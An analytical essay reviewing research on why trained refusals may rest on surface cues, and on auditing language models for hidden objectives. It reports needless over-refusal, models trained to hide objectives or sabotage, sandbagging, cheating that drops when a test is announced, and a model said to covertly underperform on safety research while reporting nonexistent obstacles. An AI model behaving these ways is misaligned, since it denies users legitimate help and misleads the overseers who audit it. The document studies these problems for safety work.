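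Developers usually train refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j).$$

The first sum is the model's loss when it should refuse the harmful requests $x_h$, the second is its loss when it should answer the harmless requests $x_b$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Neither sum depends on why the model refuses. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The deception makes this request harmful, but the request also contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video, and training associates all of these with refusal.

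Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything refused 3.63% of these harmless versions. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. This result is weak evidence about particular cues, because a model trained only on harmful requests can do perfectly by refusing everything. When harmless requests made up most of the training objective, the model refused 71% of the harmless versions and 45% of loose paraphrases that left out several details, so resemblance to the harmful requests did matter.

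The choice of harmless examples mattered even more. After training with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, the model refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school math problems. When it was trained instead with 248 based on the harmful requests, it refused 0.99% of the problems, though it also complied with somewhat more harmful requests. Math problems seldom contain alarming words, so the first model was not just reacting to such words.

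### What needless refusals reveal

Suppose a model refuses to answer "How can I kill the moss on my roof?" but answers "How can I get rid of the moss on my roof?" Both questions have the same harmless purpose, so the word "kill" must have caused the refusal. This refusal is easy to notice because it is wrong. If the same model refuses to help somebody kill a neighbor, the refusal is right, and nobody can tell from reading it whether the model refused because the request was harmful or because it contained the word "kill".

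Researchers have therefore studied this shortcut mainly through needless refusals. The XSTest test set (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts with sensitive words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. It also warns that training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse far more of these harmless ones.

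The wording of the training answers contributes to the problem. Most refusals in safety data open with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones. The copy trained on both the stock sentence and the explanation failed to answer 61% of the XSTest prompts properly, compared with 29% for the copy trained on only the explanation. Both rarely complied with harmful requests. On two test sets, the first copy complied with 2% of them each time, and the second with 2% and 6%.

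The model failed on 56% of the XSTest prompts even when every safety answer began with "Thank you for asking!" rather than a refusal, and then gave the explanation. With a fixed opening, the model's first word already depends on whether a request resembles the harmful ones, and surface cues may be enough to determine that.

Kim and Kim also planted cues, using the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they trained a model on data where the stock sentence appeared only in answers to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256. They then tested all five models on 50 harmless requests containing each word. Each model refused more of the requests containing its own word than any other model did, and three to eight more of the 50 than the other four did on average.

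This is good evidence that training can tie refusals to a single word, though the effect was modest. Kim and Kim describe results for the other words as comparable, but "money" is an exception. A model trained only on explanations answered 60% of the harmless requests about money, while the four models whose stock sentence was tied to a different word answered only 42%, so some of the effect spread beyond the planted word.

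### Which cue a model learns first

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the order in which a model learns such cues. They distinguished the user's intent from the prompt's surface cues, which include sensitive words and the fixed formatting around a chat message. They trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by rewarding them for refusing harmful requests. During training they tracked the reward, the rate of needless refusals, and how much the models' resistance to harmful requests depended on the usual formatting.

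In the first 40 steps, all three rose quickly. Between steps 40 and 100, the dependence on formatting shrank but needless refusals kept rising. After that, the reward was close to its maximum, so there was little pressure on the model to learn a better rule. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned formatting first and sensitive words second, and that training then stalled before the model had properly learned to use intent.

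They attribute the stall to the similarity of refusals. A crude cue can predict refusals almost perfectly, whereas no crude cue can predict the answers to varied math problems, so a model learning math has to keep improving. This seems plausible, and it fits Kim and Kim's result with the fixed opening. But the order of learning is an interpretation of the curves, and a rise in needless refusals could also come from growing caution about whole subjects. To show that words came second, the researchers would have to vary the words and the intent separately at each stage of training.

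Their remedy has three steps:

1. Mask each word or word fragment of a harmful request in turn, and measure how much this changes the probability of the refusal.
2. Have GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains the most influential words, and add it to the training data with a helpful answer.
3. Train the model to give the same safe answer when it can't use the formatting.

The table's figure for needless refusals is an average over three test sets, including XSTest, with 100 prompts from each. Anything short of a fully helpful answer counted as a needless refusal, including an answer with an unnecessary warning.

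| Model | Training | Needless refusals | Harmful requests resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | None added | 1.67% | 46.42% |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 74.33% | 99.91% |
| | With the remedy | 31.00% | 97.07% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | None added | 3.00% | 60.94% |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 42.33% | 99.53% |
| | With the remedy | 20.33% | 95.01% |
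| Qwen3-4B | None added | 12.33% | 70.75% |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 34.00% | 99.55% |
| | With the remedy | 18.67% | 98.29% |

(7B means 7 billion parameters.) The rows with no added training give a rough idea of how often small open models released in 2025 refuse needlessly. These models refused between 2% and 12% of prompts designed to provoke needless refusals, and they also complied with many harmful requests. The figures don't show how often today's leading models refuse needlessly, since those are far larger and their developers train them differently.

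In the 7B model, the remedy cut needless refusals by 58%, and nearly all of that came from the added harmless requests. Without them, the rate of needless refusals was still 70%. The role of the chosen words is less clear. When the experiment used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, harmless requests built around the most influential words lowered the rate from 48.67% to 28.00%. Requests built around randomly chosen words from the harmful prompts lowered it to 35.33%, about two-thirds as large an improvement, though the model then resisted fewer harmful requests. Much of the benefit may have come from showing the model harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

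Liu and colleagues also tested 150 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one that GPT-4o wrote with the same sensitive words but a different purpose. After standard training, the 7B model resisted 148 of the harmful prompts and needlessly refused 142 of the harmless ones. With the remedy, it resisted 147 harmful prompts and needlessly refused 49 harmless ones.

The model still got 91.8% of a set of math problems right, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Something shared by the harmful requests and their harmless partners must have triggered the refusals. Sensitive words are the most obvious candidate, but the partners also shared a general subject. A third set of requests, harmless and on the same subjects but without the sensitive words, would help show which of the two triggered the refusals.

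### Does a good refusal need reasoning?

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that current models refuse harmful requests without understanding why the requests are harmful. Their evidence comes from probes and from an experiment that disabled parts of several models.

They first trained a probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between the words of a text. One set of probes, trained to tell harmful requests from ordinary questions, was almost 100% accurate in every layer of the model. Another set, trained to tell right from wrong answers to commonsense questions, was close to chance in the first 11 layers and reached just over 60% later.

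Hu and colleagues then switched off the 10% of heads in those first 11 layers that had done best on the commonsense answers. The models got much worse at commonsense questions, but their safety scores barely changed.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy, before | After | Safe responses, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 41.42% | 23.83% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 48.69% | 33.41% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
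| Llama 3.2, 3B | 51.30% | 32.79% | 97.00% | 98.20% |

The experiment shows that these models could still give safe responses after losing much of their ability to answer commonsense questions, but not that they refused for the wrong reason. The intended reason for refusing is that the request is harmful, however the model recognizes the harm. A person can see that a request for help with a burglary is harmful without reasoning through it, and that judgment isn't a shortcut just because it is quick. Reasoning matters more when the harm is indirect, so a better test would use requests whose harm takes several steps to work out.

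It is also doubtful that the experiment removed reasoning in particular. The commonsense probes in the early layers performed close to chance, so the best of them may have scored highest by luck. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the selected heads had a distinct effect. Another weakness is that the safety score would count a damaged model as safe if it rambled or refused everything.

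The nearly perfect probes are weak evidence about what causes refusals. A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. These probes also may not have detected harm. The harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, so a probe could separate them by subject or phrasing alone. Probes could separate them from the earliest layers, which makes such a shortcut more likely, especially since harmfulness was among the weakest features when researchers planted it alongside competing ones.

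Training that includes reasons seems to help. When Hu and colleagues added written reasoning to the safety data for Llama 2 7B, its rate of harmful answers across many rewordings of harmful requests fell from 26.0% to 7.6%. Two models trained mainly for reasoning did much worse on the same tests, so general skill at reasoning was not enough.

Some of the written reasoning also didn't match the answer. Hu and colleagues found responses with sound reasoning and an unsafe answer, and others with faulty reasoning and a safe answer. The second kind looks like good behavior with an unintended cause. Together, the two kinds made up about 15% of responses that contained something harmful. Mismatches were counted only among those responses, so the figure doesn't measure how often a fully safe response has a bad reason behind it. Written reasoning may also differ from whatever produced the answer.

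### How many correct refusals depend on a cue

None of these rates answers the question of how often a correct refusal has an unintended cause. For that, one would start with the set $R$ of harmful requests that a model refuses. One would then remove the surface cue $s$ from each request $x_i$, keep the intent, and count how many refusals disappear:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x_i^{-s}) \text{ is not a refusal}\big].$$

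Here $x_i^{-s}$ is the request without the cue. This counterfactual test removes the cue but keeps the harmful intent, the reverse of the paired test, which kept the words and removed the intent. The two tests can give very different results because a correct refusal can depend on intent and cue in four ways. The last column of the table gives invented numbers for 100 correct refusals.

| What is enough for a refusal | Harmless request with the cue | Harmful request without the cue | Refusals |
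|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alone | Answered | Refused | 60 |
| Either one | Refused | Refused | 25 |
| Only both together | Answered | Answered | 10 |
| Cue alone | Refused | Answered | 5 |

For this model, a test with harmless partners would produce 30 needless refusals (25 + 5), while $u$ would be 15% (10 + 5). Only five cases appear in both counts, so Liu and colleagues' paired test is compatible with almost any value of $u$. As with the swapped premises in language inference, a cue that was enough to produce an answer may not have been needed for it.

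Their measurements of formatting come closer to $u$, because they changed only what surrounded the harmful request. The 7B model's rate of resistance fell by 6.5% to 18% of its original value, depending on the training method, and a 1.7B model's rate fell by 28%. With the remedy, the 7B model's rate fell by only about 4%.

These figures cover only one cue. They are also differences between overall rates, so new refusals could partly offset lost ones. "Resisted" includes responses that were harmless for other reasons, such as the model misunderstanding the request. Qwen3-4B lost about 19% even before the added refusal training, so that training can't be the only source of the dependence. Unfamiliar formatting might make a model less reliable in general.

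*Intent Laundering* (2026) examines whether models that look safe on standard test sets would still look safe if the requests kept their harmful intent but lost their overt cue words. A figure from such test sets wouldn't transfer directly to real requests, which may contain fewer alarming words. None of these studies measures $u$ for all surface cues on a sample of real requests.

The wording of a request is also evidence of intent, which makes $u$ harder to measure. If a careful reader would have no reason to suspect harm in the rewritten request, a model makes no mistake by answering it, and its earlier refusal may have been a reasonable response to the original wording. So $u$ should include only rewritten requests that independent readers still recognize as harmful.

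#### Refusals with mixed causes

Whether a refusal with mixed causes counts as unintended depends on how the causes combine. If either the harmful intent or the cue would have been enough, the model would still refuse without the cue, so it seems fair to credit the refusal to the intended cause and treat the model's needless refusals as a separate fault. If the model needed both, the refusal depends on a shortcut, because the designers meant harmful intent to be enough by itself. In the invented example, 5% of correct refusals have an unintended cause if one counts only those that the cue produced alone, 15% if one counts those that depend on it, and 40% if one counts every refusal in which it could play a role. The middle figure, $u$, is the best measure of how much good behavior would disappear if the shortcut were removed.

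Refusals that need both a harmful request and some other cue may be fairly common. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an experiment that gave four models the same requests in six languages, preceded by different notes. A note saying that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points compared with a note about deployment, but raised refusals of harmless ones by only 3.9 points. If the note had worked on its own, it should have affected both kinds of request about equally, unless the models were already refusing nearly all or nearly none of one kind. The note seems to have mattered mostly when the request was already suspect. It is not a typical shortcut, since a model could reasonably read it as a reminder of the rules. Still, some of the correct refusals recorded in a safety test might not happen outside it.

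A yes-or-no count also misses differences of degree, as it did in the tests with degraded images. If a sensitive word raises the probability of a refusal from 60% to 99%, the model will usually still refuse in a single test without the word. Repeating the test many times, or comparing the probabilities directly, would show that about 39 of every 99 refusals given with the word present depended on it.

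## A model trained to hide an objective: what it costs to detect a disposition

The refusal tests changed the wording of a request, which works when the tester already suspects a particular cue. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually doesn't know what to change. To see whether auditors could succeed anyway, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a language model an unwanted objective and asked people who didn't know what it was to find it. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. They trained it in as follows:

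1. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to one of these, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when someone asked.

The model also exploited the other five biases, which appeared in the documents but not in the second step. Learning 47 separate habits wouldn't explain this, so it is fairly good evidence of a general aim. The documents may explain part of it, though, because later work shows that a model can pick up a behavior just from documents that say it has that behavior.

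Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective in time, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into features that people can often recognize. They also tried prompts that take the model out of its assistant role. For example, a tester can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it learned to conceal as an assistant.

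Access seems to have mattered, but with four teams we can't separate its effect from differences in skill. The training data also contained the documents about the biases. The training data of a model that acquired an objective by accident would probably contain no such documents, so searching it would help less.

### Scoring the tools on many planted behaviors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since the researchers had also used this model while developing the agent.

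Another of their agents did much better at an easier task. It was told which behavior to look for, and in 88% of runs it wrote tests that distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The tasks used different models, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difficulty seems to be working out what to test for.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviors in models, including flattery, deference to mistaken users and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models per behavior, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right.

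| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its answer for it, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting its internal activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

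The last tool did harm because it often elicited confessions to faults the models didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Tools that examine a model's internals helped less than the best prompting tools. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective. The two results don't conflict, because AuditBench's agent had no training data to search.

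Success also depended on the behavior. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and deference to mistaken users in 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. In one set of models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts without extra tools and 15 times with some of the prompting tools.

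How the researchers trained the models mattered about as much. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest type, which had learned the behavior from sample conversations and then received stronger training against confessing.

Some detection failures may be due to the benchmark, since missing a behavior that a model hardly shows is weak evidence against a detection method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models, apparently from a smaller set that Sheshadri and colleagues also released. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven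 passed.

### Telling hidden objectives from harmless oddities

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team trained five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

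A second team spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate a detection rate, but the false alarms are a reason for caution about any audit that counts only successes.

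A much shorter audit was more successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade audits, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost when it summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehavior.

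Nearly all of this takes much more effort than a partial-input baseline. A single run of the AuditBench agent takes little effort, but it misses most behaviors when the agent can use only ordinary chat. Repeating the run may not help if every run misses the same behaviors, and someone still has to decide which of the agent's guesses are true.

### What would one delete to test honesty?

To test a model's honesty, an auditor can list unintended reasons for telling the truth, such as wanting the user's approval or expecting someone to check, and remove them while keeping the facts the same. An honest model should still tell the truth. The test has to be indirect because honesty isn't part of the input, so an auditor can't withhold it like the image in an image question. To test for care about the user, an auditor could keep the user's interests fixed and vary whether the user would notice careless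 work.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes a similar test in reverse, which added a reason to behave well. The test gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

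For Fable 5.2, 93% of runs were honest with the line and 66% without it. If the line never caused any cheating, then

$$\frac{93 - 66}{93} \approx 29\%$$

of the honest runs in the announced test depended on the announcement. This is the same kind of quantity as $u$, the share of correct refusals that depend on a cue. But it comes from a single task designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the work very tentative, so we shouldn't expect 29% in ordinary use.

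Other researchers have removed the expectation of a test from the model itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, edited what models wrote while reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, deleting remarks about being in a test increased covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and adding such remarks reduced them. Anthropic suppressed a signal inside one of its models that distinguishes tests from conversations, and misaligned behavior increased moderately, according to a passage from its report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Random changes had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

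These experiments remove only one unintended reason. A model that stays honest without it might have another, and nobody has a complete list.

A case from OpenAI shows how easy it is to leave something off the list. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a report in which OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it helped with safety research. They then built matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the stated purpose was to improve capabilities, and about 10% when it was to improve safety. This counterfactual test is easy to run, but the researchers thought of it only after they had seen the problem in their own work.

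### When the model recognizes the test

A test of dispositions may not work if the model knows it is being tested, whereas deleting an image works either way. Current models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family.

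A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and if it does, it may not say so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

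Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though the models more often suspected they were being evaluated there. Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

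The models' beliefs about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the input. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

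OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so such a test can still help developers choose between two models. But estimating how often a model behaves well requires accurate scores, and these were off by a different amount for each model.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always matter this much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested have little effect on its behavior. The effect seems to vary with the model and the task, so an auditor can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

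### What a detection rate can tell us

By planting hidden objectives in models, researchers can measure how often audits find such objectives, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the researchers chose how many models would have one. The detection rate is still useful for interpreting audits of ordinary models, especially audits that find nothing.

As an invented example, suppose auditors find 60% of planted objectives, then examine 20 ordinary models and find none. Let $\pi$ be the share of ordinary models with a hidden objective and $s$ the share of those objectives that audits find. The chance of finding none in 20 models is

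$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - s\pi)^{20}.$$

If 10% of ordinary models had a hidden objective, auditors who detect 60% of such models would still find none 29% of the time. We can rule out only values of $\pi$ that would make finding none very unlikely. The table's last column uses a 5% chance as the limit.

| Share of natural objectives that audits find | Chance of finding none in 20 if 10% of models have one | Highest rate not ruled out |
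|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 14% |
| 60% | 29% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% | 70% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% |

If an audit detects 60% of hidden objectives, the 20 clean audits are compatible with any rate of hidden objectives from zero to 23%. A clean audit is somewhat more informative about a single model. If a model had a 10% chance of having a hidden objective before the audit, a clean result lowers that to about 4%, assuming auditors never flag a model that doesn't have one.

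The 23% figure assumes that the 20 models are a fair sample of the models we care about. Twenty versions from one developer might share the same training flaw, in which case they'd count as fewer than 20 independent samples. The figure also assumes that auditors apply the same standard of proof to both groups. An AuditBench agent knows there is something to find and can name ten possible objectives, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model has to be willing to report nothing. Auditors who applied a stricter standard would find fewer real objectives.

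The 60% is an estimate. If it came from six successes in ten attempts, the true figure could plausibly be between 26% and 88%. At 26%, the highest rate not ruled out would be 53%.

Estimating how often models misbehave is no easier when an audit does find something. OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. But РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often such behavior occurs in real use.

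### Are planted objectives easier or harder to find?

The table's most important assumption is that audits find natural objectives as often as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think planted ones are easier to find. Training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, recognizable part of its internal activity, while a disposition that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this, reporting that the changes from such narrow training are concentrated in a few directions in the model's weights. An auditor can also compare a model that has a planted objective with the original, but there may be no clean version to compare if the objective emerged during ordinary training.

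Researchers often train models with planted dispositions to hide those dispositions, but an accidental disposition may come with no such training. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that learned directly to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, never needs to reason about it, so reading its reasoning won't expose it. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might say so in its reasoning. They add that such a model might also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

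Astra's underperformance doesn't fit either view well. Nobody had trained it to hide the behavior, yet in most of the sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag the behavior as misaligned. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model underperformed on tasks it judged dubious instead of openly refusing them. Monitors that look for scheming could easily miss this kind of underperformance.

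Whether planted behaviors are easier to find than natural ones probably depends on the auditing method. The evidence that they are easier to find is strongest for methods that compare a model's internals before and after training. In audits by conversation, a planted behavior can be harder to find if the model was trained not to confess it than a natural behavior the model does not hide. AuditBench's success rates were more than twice as high for one kind of planted model as for another, so no single figure is likely to fit natural objectives.

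Auditors could get a more relevant figure from dispositions that nobody planted. When staff or users discover one by chance, as happened with Astra, the developer could give the model to auditors who haven't heard about it and record how many find it. The figure would still cover only dispositions that somebody had been able to notice.
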